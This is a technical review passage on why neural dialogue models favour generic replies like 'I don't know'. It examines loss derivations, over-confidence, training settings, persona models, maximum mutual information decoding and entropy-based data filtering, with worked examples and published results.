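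*Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), tries to derive the dull replies mathematically. It splits the loss for a reply *Y* to a message *X* into two parts. If *S*(*Y*) is the set of words in the reply, then

$$-\log p(Y|X) = -\log p(S(Y)|X) - \log p(Y|S(Y),X)$$

The first part of the loss comes from choosing the words, and the second comes from putting them in order. The two parts add up exactly to the total loss because a reply determines its own set of words. A network chooses and orders words in one pass, so the split describes the loss rather than how the network works.

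For word selection, Wu and colleagues assume that the words of a reply are independent of one another given the message. Under this assumption, a model does best by giving each word a probability proportional to its frequency among all the good replies. They list six replies to a message about the film *Metropolis*. One praises the background art, another praises the director, and another asks whether there was a book. Words such as "I" and "film" recur across the list, while "background", "art" and "director" each occur once, so the common words receive the most probability. They also use the assumption to derive an upper limit on the probability of a reply, and this limit falls as the number of good replies, *K*, rises.

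The probabilities of *K* different replies cannot add up to more than one, so on average each has a probability of at most 1/*K*. Yoshida and colleagues describe this dilution, and it is the most robust part of the analysis because it holds whether or not the words in a reply are independent. Independence is a strange assumption for a model that predicts each word from the words before it. In real replies, "Fritz" makes "director" much more likely.

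The argument about word order is more ambitious. Wu and colleagues conclude that for a reply that is not universal,

$$\log p(Y|S(Y),X) \approx \log\frac{p(Y|S(Y))}{p(Y|S(Y)) + K\epsilon}$$

where *p*(*Y*|*S*(*Y*)) is the probability of this arrangement of the words regardless of the message, and ε is a very small number that stands for competing replies built from the same words. As the message no longer appears on the right, they infer that training mainly teaches the model to be grammatical with the words it has chosen.

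Whether this follows depends on values they never specify. Take *K* = 5 and ε = 0.000001. If the arrangement has a probability of 0.01, the fraction is 0.9995, so the order is practically settled and training has nothing left to improve. If the arrangement's probability is 0.000001, the fraction is one sixth, and fluency matters a great deal. They do claim in one lemma that universal replies take up nearly all the probability of any given set of words, which would make the arrangement's probability very small for specific replies.

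That lemma rests on Zipf's law, under which the word of rank *i* in a frequency list has a probability of about 0.1/*i*. The thousand most frequent words then make up more than 69% of running text. One line of the printed proof omits the factor of 0.1, which gives about 69 common words in a ten-word reply. Wu and colleagues infer that over a third of the possible replies built from a set of words are universal. But a reply made of common words does not necessarily fit many messages. For example, "My mother died last night" contains no rare words but suits very few conversations.

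They also assume that every reply has the same length and that every specific reply answers *K* different messages. In their dataset of nearly six million pairs from the Chinese social network Douban, 70% of messages had only one reply and each reply occurred about 1.33 times. Taken literally, *K* is close to one, the value they use to explain why translation doesn't have this problem. As in DailyDialog, *K* has to mean the replies people might have given rather than those in the dataset.

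Even with better assumptions, the derivation could not show that the loss itself favours dull replies, because the true distribution of human replies minimises the loss, however one splits it. Wu and colleagues name the loss's "insufficient constraint" as the primary reason for universal replies, and they went on to add a ranking term to it. But they trace that weakness to how replies are distributed in conversation, and their mathematics supports only this second claim.

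### Does the model lose touch with the message?

A model may also average over messages because it makes too little use of them. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) reviewed three existing explanations for dull replies: an unsuitable objective, a lack of variability and a weak signal from the message. They added a fourth, over-confidence.

Researchers used "lack of variability" to mean that a trained network computes the same probabilities every time it reads the same message. To fix this, they fed the network a random variable along with the message. Jiang and de Rijke object that the variety then comes from the random variable, and the underlying model is still as dull as before.

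The weak-signal explanation concerns the network's design. In a basic sequence-to-sequence model, the message enters the reply only once, as the starting state of the second network, and its influence fades as the reply grows. An attention mechanism counters this by letting the network look back at every word of the message at each step. Tao and colleagues, cited by Jiang and de Rijke, argue that ordinary attention focuses on a few parts of the message and that several attention mechanisms side by side produce more diverse replies. A stronger signal probably helps, but ordinary attention did not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues' dialogue model had it, and its replies were still nearly a fifth shorter than people's.

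To examine over-confidence, Jiang and de Rijke trained a model without attention and plotted its ten highest token probabilities at each step of a reply. The reply was to a message that proposed recognising the brilliance in everyone, or in mankind as a whole. The top probability rose with each token, and the reply began to repeat itself towards the end. A model with attention showed the same trend and ended on the irrelevant word "overlapping". They call this a snowball effect, in which a faulty probability early in the reply distorts everything after it.

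Two plots for one message are weak evidence, and rising probabilities do not by themselves show over-confidence. People can also predict the end of a sentence better than its beginning. Almost any English speaker would complete "I have no idea what you're talking" with "about". A model is over-confident if the tokens to which it gives 90% probability are right less than 90% of the time, and the plots do not show whether this is so. A snowball effect would also not explain why a model starts a dull reply. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem*, Khayrallah and Sedoc scored replies token by token and found that "I don't know" had a relatively high score from the first token, although in some models its lead grew towards the end.

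Jiang and de Rijke proposed two remedies but did not test them. A confidence penalty adds a term to the loss that rewards spreading probability over more tokens. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target that gives most of the probability to the human's token and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. They regarded over-confidence as a common symptom of over-fitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely. Khayrallah and Sedoc's experiments suggest otherwise.

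### Models that had not learned their own data

Under Grice's maxims, a speaker should be informative (Quantity), truthful (Quality), relevant (Relation) and clear (Manner). *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* illustrates the first three with the question "What color is grass?" The answer "I don't know" violates Quantity, "Grass is purple" violates Quality and "I like pizza" violates Relation.

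"I don't know" violates Grice's maxim of Quantity only if the speaker could have given more information. Khayrallah and Sedoc therefore test models mainly on messages from the training data, which already includes a human reply to each one. Their score, Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ), is the percentage of messages for which a model gives the human reply a higher score than "I don't know." They average the log-probability over tokens so that long replies aren't penalized just for their length.

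Researchers trained models on DailyDialog, first with settings borrowed from translation between languages with little data, then with the best settings from a wide search. They chose the best settings by METEOR, computed against several human replies per message. They repeated this on the data after entropy filtering, which removes pairs whose message has many different replies or whose reply follows many different messages. Crowdworkers rated the replies to 100 messages from 1 to 5.

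| Model | RUQ, training data | RUQ, test data | METEOR | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed settings | 28.5% | 12.2% | 12.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Borrowed settings, filtered data | 37.9% | 15.5% | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Best settings | 95.3% | 35.7% | 17.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Best settings, filtered data | 89.2% | 30.7% | 17.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
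| Human replies | – | – | – | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

With the borrowed settings, the model scored "I don't know" higher than the reply it had trained on for 71.5% of messages. Filtering lowered this to 62.1%, and searching for better settings lowered it to 4.7%. If competing replies in the data were the only cause, filtering should have lowered the figure further. However, filtering can only remove pairs whose message or reply appears more than once in the file, and most messages and replies appear only once.

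On the unfiltered data, the best model had the same vocabulary size and learning rate as the first. The search had changed only the settings that keep a network from fitting its data too closely. One of these is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The search cut the main dropout rate from 0.4 to zero and a second one from 0.2 to 0.1. It also raised label smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4. That increase gives some support to Jiang and de Rijke's proposal, and Khayrallah and Sedoc found label smoothing helpful in general. But the first model already had a fair amount of it and still favoured "I don't know". Since the best model had almost no dropout, the first had probably fitted its data too loosely, and a network that cannot learn the details of individual exchanges falls back on what they have in common.

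This weakens the claim that the likelihood objective is at fault. All four models were trained to make human replies probable, with label smoothing as the only adjustment, yet their scores ranged from 28.5% to 95.3%. When most messages in the data have a single reply, an objective that credits only that reply reaches its optimum when the model makes it more probable than any alternative. The first model's low score therefore shows that training stopped far from this optimum, not that the optimum itself is flawed.

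The ratings suggest that tuning improved the replies only slightly. On the unfiltered data, interestingness rose from 2.6 to 2.7, against 4.0 for human replies, and coherence rose from 3.5 to 3.8. Fluency did not change. Comparing replies to 480 messages, judges preferred the tuned model's reply 36.5% of the time and the untuned model's 36.3%. The tuned model's replies were clearly more varied, however, with 18.0 different word pairs per hundred, compared with 10.3 for the untuned model. With filtered data, tuning made the replies more interesting but slightly less coherent.

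The scores on test data help explain the discrepancy. For messages outside the training data, even the best model scored "I don't know" above the human reply in 64.3% of cases. A correct model can also do this, as in the example with the names, so the figure alone does not prove an error, but it does show that the 95.3% is due in large part to memorization of the training data.

The test score may also be too high. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23.15% of DailyDialog's test examples are identical to training examples, probably because the websites it came from shared teaching material. If the same was true of Khayrallah and Sedoc's copy, and their models treated these duplicates like the rest of the training data, the share of new messages for which the human reply won rose only from about 7% to about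 18%. Choosing settings by METEOR may also have favoured models that memorise. One model's score on a short-phrase version of BLEU dropped from about 34 to 8 when Wen and colleagues removed near-copies of training examples from the test data.

In the strangest example, a model answered "Nice to see you, Patrick." with "Bob! I hear your team won the match." This reply is far from generic, and it matched the human reply word for word. The message doesn't mention Bob, a team or a match, so the model must have produced the reply from memory.

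### What the message leaves out

People who greet Bob know who he is and what his team did on Saturday. A model trained on lines from subtitles or Twitter has no name, no past and no view of the scene. If it is asked for its name, answering "Robert" would violate Grice's maxim of Quality, because it has no evidence for this. "I don't know" may be the more honest reply. Wei and colleagues concluded that giving a model more information should help, because fewer replies would then be plausible. This can be tested with models that have a persona, a description or record of who is speaking.

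Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, describe the most likely reply as in effect a consensus of everyone in the training data. They gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that the network received at every step of writing that user's replies. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) compares these with the lists of numbers that represent words in such networks. Training adjusts both together, and users who reply in similar ways end up with similar numbers. So if one user who sounds British has said where they live, that answer can influence the model's reply for another British-sounding user who was never asked.

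Knowing the speaker lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. Over a reply of five tokens, that drop makes the human reply about 1.75 times as probable on average. In the earlier OpenSubtitles example, "I don't know." was about 25 times as probable as "My name is Robert." The comparison is rough, because the models and data differ and a persona should matter more for questions about names than for the average tweet, but it suggests that the gain was far from closing such gaps.

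Li and colleagues also reported that a persona helped more when they decoded by likelihood than when they re-ranked replies by mutual information. They reasoned that the persona had already made the replies less bland, leaving less for re-ranking to improve. The persona raised BLEU from 0.92 to 1.12 with likelihood and from 1.41 to 1.66 with mutual information. They report these gains as 21.7% and 11.7%, but the second is actually 17.7%, and it is the larger gain in absolute terms. The difference between the gains is too small to support their argument.

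In sample replies from Li and colleagues, the ordinary model, which had no speaker information, answered "What company do you work for?" with "I work for a company." The persona model's answers for ten randomly chosen users included a café, a gas station, retail and customer service, though one user still got "I work for a company" and another "I don't know". When asked about its hometown and dinner, the ordinary model already gave specific answers, Canada and fish and chips. The consensus reply is therefore not always generic, and in these cases the persona mainly changed which specific answer the model gave. Judges compared the two models only for consistency, so there is no count of how many generic replies the persona removed. Li and colleagues called their gains "not spectacular".

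In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) supplied the information in plain sentences. They asked crowdworkers to invent 1,155 characters with profiles such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Pairs of workers then played these characters and chatted to get to know each other, producing the 162,064 utterances of the Persona-Chat collection. The results suggest that information helps only if the network can find the part it needs. Perplexity worsened from 38.08 to 40.53 when the researchers put the profile in front of the conversation, but improved to 34.54 in a model that stored each profile sentence separately and weighed the sentences by relevance at every step.

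Even this gain disappeared with profiles that other workers had rewritten to avoid the original words, for instance by turning "I like basketball" into "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". Perplexity with these profiles was 38.21, no better than with no profile. The network had mostly learned to reuse words from its profile, and much less to infer what a person with those traits might say.

In live conversations, people picked the model's true profile out of two 72% of the time, compared with 51%, about chance, for the model without a profile. But they rated the model with a profile no more engaging, giving it 3.13 out of 5 compared with 3.18 for the one without. Among models that chose replies from a stored list, the best one's engagement score fell from 3.88 to 3.50 when it was given a profile. The kind of conversation in the training data seems to have mattered more. The Persona-Chat model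 scored 3.18 even without a profile, while models trained on subtitles or Twitter scored between 1.75 and 2.22. The comparison is not quite fair, because the judges were themselves playing Persona-Chat characters and most of the other models had a different design. Still, Zhang and colleagues had told the workers who wrote the Persona-Chat conversations to both ask and answer questions, which gave those who followed the instruction less reason to write "I don't know".

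Facts about the world had a clearer effect than facts about the speaker. *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (2017) describes a system that reads short texts related to the conversation before it replies. Judges rated its best version significantly more informative than an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model and about as appropriate. The system sometimes repeated a fact word for word, brought in an irrelevant one or combined contradictory facts. Missing information thus explains only some of the dullness. Wei and colleagues thought that context could never fully solve the problem, because what people say next is partly random.

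## How does maximum mutual information decoding work, and what did it achieve?

Replies such as "I don't know" have an advantage over more specific ones because they can follow almost any message. Maximum mutual information (MMI) decoding counters this by comparing a reply's probability after the current message with its probability in general. The comparison favors replies that are rare in general but fairly likely after this message over those that are common everywhere.

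Speech recognition researchers had trained models with maximum mutual information (MMI) since the 1980s. Li and colleagues also called it an objective function, but they never trained a dialogue model on it. They considered such training difficult and wanted to adjust the strength of the penalty without training a new network each time. Instead, they trained ordinary models by maximum likelihood and used MMI only to choose a reply. This did not change the probability a model had learned to give "I don't know".

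### The criterion

For a message *X* and a reply *Y*, the mutual information of the pair is

$$\log\frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}$$

where *p*(*X*,*Y*) is the probability that the two occur together. If the reply had nothing to do with the message, *p*(*X*,*Y*) would equal *p*(*X*)*p*(*Y*) and the logarithm would be zero. Since *p*(*X*,*Y*) = *p*(*X*)*p*(*Y*|*X*), the probability of the message cancels out and leaves a difference of two terms:

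$$\log p(Y|X) - \log p(Y)$$

Li and colleagues added a weight, λ, to control the penalty on common replies, and chose the reply

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_Y \{\log p(Y|X) - \lambda \log p(Y)\}$$

With λ = 0, this is the usual search for the most likely reply, and with λ = 1 it maximizes the full mutual information.

Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the same rule. It states that log *p*(*Y*) = log *p*(*Y*|*X*) + log *p*(*X*) − log *p*(*X*|*Y*), and substituting this for log *p*(*Y*) gives

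$$(1-\lambda)\log p(Y|X) + \lambda\log p(X|Y) - \lambda\log p(X)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it cannot affect the choice:

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_Y \{(1-\lambda)\log p(Y|X) + \lambda\log p(X|Y)\}$$

The new quantity, *p*(*X*|*Y*), is the probability of the message given the reply. It measures how well someone could guess the message from the reply alone. The message is easier to guess from "Twenty-five", which suggests a question about age or number, than from "I don't know", which could answer thousands of questions.

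With exact probabilities, the two forms would always choose the same reply. In practice, the probabilities are estimates that may not be consistent with one another, and each form requires a different search, so Li and colleagues got different results from the two.

### How large can the penalty be?

Suppose a model is choosing among a dull reply, a specific one and a garbled one. The dull reply has an overall probability, *p*(*Y*), of 0.0045, matching the 0.45% of subtitle lines that contained "I don't know". Each score below is log *p*(*Y*|*X*) − λ log *p*(*Y*), using natural logarithms, and the model chooses the reply with the highest score.

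| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability overall | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.02 | 0.0045 | −3.91 | −2.29 | −0.13 |
| Specific | 0.01 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | −1.15 | 3.45 |
| Garbled | 0.000001 | 10⁻¹² | −13.82 | −5.53 | 5.53 |

Without a penalty, the dull reply scores higher because it is twice as probable as the specific one after this message. But it is also 450 times as probable overall, so a fairly small penalty is enough to reverse the ranking. The specific reply scores higher once λ exceeds log 2 / log 450, or about 0.11.

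The garbled reply gains even more from the penalty as λ rises, because it is so rare. It is 10,000 times less probable than the specific reply after this message, but 10 million times less probable overall. It therefore scores higher than the specific reply when λ exceeds log 10,000 / log 10,000,000, or about 0.57.

Li and colleagues found that this form of the rule tended to select ungrammatical replies. They wrote that in theory this should not happen with λ below 1, because the first term should always penalize an ungrammatical sentence more. The example shows that it can happen even in theory, because their argument holds only if the message does not raise the garbled reply's probability by a larger factor than the specific reply's. In the example, the message makes the specific reply 1,000 times as probable as usual and the garbled one a million times as probable.

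Such numbers are plausible. A jumble like "wedding the parents played" is very rare, but it is slightly more likely after a message about a wedding. Errors in the estimates can also favor garbled replies. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave too much probability to its long tail of unsuitable tokens, and an error of this kind in *p*(*Y*|*X*) raises a garbled reply's score. Underestimating *p*(*Y*) raises it too, by 6.9λ if the estimate is a thousand times too low.

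### Penalizing only the first words

Li and colleagues called their first practical version MMI-antiLM, short for "anti-language model". A language model supplies *p*(*Y*), and because it gives fluent sentences a higher probability than clumsy ones, subtracting its score penalizes fluency along with dullness. Their solution was to apply the penalty only to the first *m* tokens of a reply of *n* tokens:

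$$\log p(Y|X) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{\min(m,n)} \log p(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

(They print the cut-off as a factor of zero inside a product, which taken literally would make the whole product zero for any longer reply, but their explanation makes the intention clear.)

They cut the penalty off after the first words of a reply for two reasons. Those words largely determine the rest, so penalizing "I don't" is enough to make the decoder produce a different reply. The influence of the message also fades as the reply grows, and they had noticed that ungrammatical stretches tended to come late, especially in long sentences. Weakening the penalty gradually worked no better than cutting it off.

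In the example, suppose that the specific and garbled replies both begin with words that have an overall probability of 0.001. Each then gains 6.9λ, so the specific reply stays ahead by 9.2 for any λ. If the opening of the dull reply has an overall probability of 0.02, the specific reply overtakes it at a λ of about 0.23 instead of 0.11. The cut-off thus removes the danger from sentences that go wrong late, but λ must be somewhat larger.

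It does not prevent replies that are odd from the first word. When Li and colleagues gave this version the three subtitle questions that had produced "I don't know", that reply disappeared from the top of the lists. The answers to "What is your name?" included "Peter." and "My name is John.", but also "Blue!". The answers to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight." and "Long.". A one-word reply falls entirely within the penalized opening, so it gets the full benefit of being rare.

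### Re-ranking with a reverse model

The second version, MMI-bidi, uses the form with *p*(*X*|*Y*), the probability of the message given the reply. A decoder cannot apply it word by word, because this probability is unknown until the reply is complete. Li and colleagues therefore first used an ordinary beam search with a beam of 200 to collect an N-best list of complete replies. The list grew much longer than 200 because the search set finished replies aside at each step and kept extending 200 unfinished ones. They then used a reverse model to score how probable the message was given each reply. This model had the same design and was trained on the same conversations, with messages and replies swapped.

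Re-ranking an N-best list largely avoids garbled replies, since the list seldom contains any, but it can only select from the replies in the list. For "What is your name?", the first three entries were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." If a list contained only such variants, re-ranking with the reverse model would not produce a better reply. Li and colleagues also tried a standard method for making lists less repetitive, but it changed the wording without changing the meaning, for example producing "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know", and did not improve performance.

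*Teaching Machines to Converse* proposes changing the beam search to rank the continuations of each partial reply and subtract from their scores a penalty that grows with rank. Suppose a beam of two has kept "I" and "My", and the log-probabilities are −1.0 for "I don't", −1.2 for "I can't", −1.3 for "My name" and −1.6 for "My dad". Ordinary beam search would keep the two that begin with "I". With a penalty of 0.5 times the rank, "I don't" scores −1.5, "My name" −1.8 and "I can't" −2.2, so the search keeps one continuation of each opening.

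Every additional token lowers a reply's probability, so Li and colleagues added a bonus for each token to both versions of MMI, with a maximum of 20 tokens. They set the bonus and λ with minimum error rate training, a machine translation procedure that searches for the weights that give the best BLEU score on a separate development set. They noted that optimizing for BLEU tended to weight the forward and reverse models roughly equally, which corresponds to a λ near 0.5.

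### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

Li and colleagues trained one set of models on 23 million Twitter conversations and another on OpenSubtitles. They tested the OpenSubtitles models on 2,000 pairs of lines from film scripts, because the subtitle files do not show who is speaking.

| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 | Film BLEU | Film distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
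| Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.148 | – | – |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |
| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | 0.351 | – | – |
| The same, with neural re-ranking | 4.44 | 0.358 | – | – |

On Twitter, MMI-bidi raised BLEU by 21% and distinct-2 to two and a half times the baseline. On film dialogue, MMI-antiLM raised BLEU by 36% and distinct-2 to nearly five times the baseline, although both baselines were very low. Two of the percentages in the paper are wrong. It reports the BLEU gain of MMI-bidi on film dialogue as 28.2%, but a rise from 1.28 to 1.44 is 12.5%. It also reports the distinct-2 gain for MMI-antiLM as 407%, which should be 385%.

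The sizes of these gains also changed from one publication to the next. In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, MMI-bidi raised Twitter BLEU from 3.62 to 4.61, a slightly larger gain, but distinct-2 only from 0.070 to 0.117. The film dialogue results changed more. Li and colleagues had attributed MMI-bidi's weaker results there to conservative N-best lists, which gave re-ranking little variety to choose from. But the dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports a film BLEU of 7.16 for the baseline, 7.60 for MMI-antiLM and 8.26 for MMI-bidi, which now also had the most varied output. More varied lists might have helped MMI-bidi, but they would not explain why the baseline's score rose more than fivefold, and neither does the dissertation. Both MMI versions beat the likelihood baseline every time, but it remains unclear which of them is better for film dialogue.

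Some of the BLEU gain may come from the tuning. Li and colleagues chose the MMI weights, including the length bonus, to maximise BLEU, but they report no baseline with its own tuned length bonus. That baseline would have separated the effect of mutual information from the effect of better reply length.

### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare MMI-bidi with the other Twitter systems on 1,000 test messages, with five judges for each pair of replies. The gain is the average difference between the two systems' scores. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, a gain of 0.11 could mean that judges preferred MMI-bidi 50% of the time and the other system 39% of the time.

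| MMI-bidi compared with | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Phrase-based translation | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| The same, with neural re-ranking | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The gain over the baseline is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. It may be larger where MMI changed the reply, because identical replies counted as ties. For example, both systems answered "I am off all week next week" with "What time you going?".

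However, the judges had been told to prefer specific replies, which is nearly what MMI itself does. Their preferences therefore show that the method achieved its aim, but are weaker evidence that people would enjoy talking to it. Judges also rated the overall quality of MMI-bidi's replies on their own, giving them an average of 3.84 out of 5. They did not rate the baseline this way, which makes the score less useful.

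The test set also favoured MMI. Its makers had selected the Twitter conversations partly for relevance and interest, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that dull replies would therefore tend to score lower. The development set, on which they tuned λ, came from the same selection. On an ordinary sample of Twitter conversations, where many replies are bland, the best λ and the gain in BLEU would probably both be smaller.

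A direct count of generic replies would have avoided some of these problems. Li and colleagues found that four stock replies made up 32% of the baseline's output, but they give no matching figure for MMI. Their samples suggest that MMI produced fewer generic replies. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the film baseline answered "I don't know." and MMI-antiLM answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But MMI-antiLM answered "I'm losing my grip." with "I'm the only one in the world.", which Li and colleagues called completely irrelevant. In reply to a Twitter joke about signing a footballer, MMI-bidi replaced the baseline's "I'll see what I can do" with "I sure hope so". The new reply fits the message better, but it would also fit many others.

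### Relevance or diversity?

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* that MMI-bidi does not address diversity in the broad sense. The reverse model scores how predictable the message is from the reply, which they regard as a matter of relevance.

The formula compares one reply with one message and has no term for how much the reply differs from the model's other replies. A model that answered every question about names with "My name is Robert" would not be penalized for the repetition. But rewarding relevance in this sense brings some variety, because a reply that the model gives to every message gives no information about which message prompted it. The human comparisons also fit the view that the formula rewards relevance rather than variety. The translation systems produced more distinct word pairs than MMI-bidi, but judges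 preferred MMI-bidi by a wide margin.

If replies were scored only on relevance, measured by how easily the message can be guessed from the reply, a copy of the message would often score best. The forward probability normally prevents this because people seldom repeat what was just said to them.

MMI also penalizes "I don't know" when it is the honest answer, as when someone asks a model trained on subtitles how old it is. The criterion does not distinguish between a speaker who is withholding an answer and one who has none.

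Re-ranking does not always increase variety. In *SMRT Chatbots*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) re-ranked lists of 100 replies from a model trained on DailyDialog. They tried five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.1 did best on automatic measures of quality. Even with this value, METEOR was 12.7, compared with 12.8 without re-ranking, and the number of different word pairs per hundred fell from 11.6 to 10.1. For a second model, trained on paraphrases of the human replies, that number fell from 17.4 to 15.7. Since the smallest value did best and still did slightly worse than no re-ranking, the reverse model seems to have contributed nothing useful here. They do not explain why. DailyDialog has only about 80,000 turns, compared with Li and colleagues' 23 million conversations, so the reverse model may have learned too little about which messages go with which replies.

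Khayrallah and Sedoc did not ask judges to compare replies with and without MMI, so the evidence for the loss comes only from automatic scores. The loss is still a reason not to treat MMI as a dependable cure. In their work on Gricean Quantity, they conclude that a preference for "I don't know" over the human reply is a fault in the model, to be corrected in the data or the model before decoding. That is the right place to correct it if the preference comes from poor training. But if a correct model's most probable reply is dull, as in the example with the 98 names, the model has no fault to correct, and changing the decoding rule is reasonable.

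### From N-best lists to large language models

Researchers soon made MMI re-ranking a standard part of dialogue systems. Li and colleagues used it in their persona models, with a reverse model that was given no information about the speaker. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse*, re-ranking raised the ordinary model's BLEU score on Twitter by 53%, more than twice the gain from adding a persona. On scripts from television series, re-ranking raised BLEU only from 1.60 to 1.70. Microsoft also offered PersonalityChat, a system based on Li and colleagues' work, as a commercial service on Azure.

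Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, applied the idea to a larger model. They trained GPT-2 further on 147 million Reddit exchanges. For each message, a version with 345 million parameters generated 16 replies by top-*k* sampling with *k* = 10. A reverse model of the same size then selected the reply that made the message most probable. This amounts to MMI-bidi with λ = 1, because the forward probability is not used after the candidates are sampled. In the worked example, λ = 1 would favour the garbled reply, but a reply with a probability of one in a million is very unlikely to appear among 16 samples.

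The re-ranked replies scored higher than those from greedy search on distinct-2 (45.6% against 26.3%) and METEOR (11.23 against 9.81), but lower on BLEU (3.94 against 4.56). Judges found them more informative than the plain model's replies in 54% of comparisons and less informative in 41%, and preferred them for relevance by 52% to 40%. Judges also rated the re-ranked replies more informative than human replies, by 50% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes the judges did not know.

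These results do not isolate the effect of the reverse model. Zhang and colleagues report no scores for top-*k* samples without re-ranking, so some of the added variety may come from sampling. The re-ranked replies were also longer, at 17.2 words on average, against 12.2, which gave them more room to be informative. Beam search had an even higher distinct-2, 48.7%, but the judges found its replies less informative than the plain model's, so in this experiment too, variety alone did not ensure better ratings. Training the model directly on the reverse score failed because the model learned to repeat the message.

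*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) uses the same subtraction in a decoding method for large language models. One component of the method favours tokens specific to the current context over common ones such as "the" and "is". Before generation, the model runs once on an empty context, typically just a start-of-text marker, and scores every token in its vocabulary. At each later step, the method subtracts these scores from the current ones to estimate how much the context has raised each token's score. This needs neither a separate language model nor a reverse model. None of the empty contexts tested was best for every task.

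The new method penalizes common words, whereas MMI-antiLM penalized common replies. It subtracts the same baseline scores at every step, and these reflect only how likely a token is at the start of a text. "Know" is an unusual first word, so the subtraction would favor it even after "I don't", where it is highly predictable. Li and colleagues' language model read the preceding words of the reply, so it would have given "know" almost no bonus there.

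## Can training be changed so that dull replies become less likely?

MMI decoding does not change the probability that a trained model assigns to "I don't know". Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to lower that probability during training. They deleted dull replies from the training data or gave them less weight, and some added penalties to the loss.

Training can be changed to make dull replies less likely in two ways. If a model fits its data poorly, better training may bring it closer to how people reply and remove any excess probability it gave to dull replies. Training can also pull the model away from the human frequencies. This is the only way to make a name the most likely reply in the example of the 98 names, because the perfect model already gives "I don't know" its true share of 2%. Perplexity on new human replies is a rough guide to which has happened. It should fall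 if the model has moved closer to human replies and rise if it has moved away.

### Deleting replies that can follow anything

Csaky and colleagues blamed the data, and looked for a way to find generic utterances without a hand-made list. For each reply *Y*, they computed the entropy of the messages that it follows:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{X} p(X|Y)\log_2 p(X|Y)$$

Here *p*(*X*|*Y*) is the share of the reply's occurrences that come after message *X*. A reply that follows eight different messages equally often has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0, however common it is. If "You're welcome" followed "Thank you" 97 times and three other messages once each, its entropy would be 0.24 bits. The measure therefore separates generic replies from merely frequent ones. They computed a message's entropy the same way, from the replies that follow it.

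In DailyDialog, 87% of utterances had an entropy of 0, and the highest values were around 7 bits, equivalent to 128 equally frequent partners. Csaky and colleagues deleted every pair whose reply had more than 1 bit of entropy, which removed 7.0% of the data. Deleting pairs by the entropy of the message removed 5.6%, and applying both rules removed 12.2%. The threshold is low enough that the filter deletes some replies on very little evidence, since a reply that occurs only three times, after three different messages, has 1.58 bits.

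Exact matching also misses variants, such as "How are you?" followed by different names. To catch these, the researchers grouped similar utterances and computed the entropy of each group, but this worked less well. One group contained over 5,000 unrelated utterances, and they had to exempt it from the filter.

They trained a transformer, the network design behind most later language models, on the full and the filtered data. They tested it when its loss on held-out data was lowest and again after 150 passes through the training data, long after that loss had begun to rise. BLEU-1, used below, is a version of BLEU that counts only single words.

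| Training | Data | Words per reply | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To lowest held-out loss | All | 8.6 | 0.0290 | 0.149 | 14.2 |
| To lowest held-out loss | Generic replies deleted | 10.9 | 0.0266 | 0.150 | 16.1 |
| 150 passes | All | 11.5 | 0.0465 | 0.297 | 33.3 |
| 150 passes | Generic replies deleted | 12.2 | 0.0438 | 0.289 | 33.8 |
| Human replies | – | 14.1 | 0.0488 | 0.362 | – |

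With the shorter training, deleting generic replies improved 16 of the 17 automatic measures, though it barely changed distinct-2. Longer training on the full data doubled distinct-2. Some of that gain probably comes from memorisation, because many test examples also appear in the training set. Still, the comparison is consistent with Khayrallah and Sedoc's finding that better training settings did more than this filter to keep "I don't know" from scoring higher than the human reply.

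With the shorter training, deleting messages with many replies made the output less varied (a distinct-2 of 0.130) than no filtering did, and slightly lowered BLEU-1. Csaky and colleagues had expected these messages to be the larger problem. The result suggests that stock replies harm a model more than open questions do, although the difference between the two filters nearly disappeared after 150 passes.

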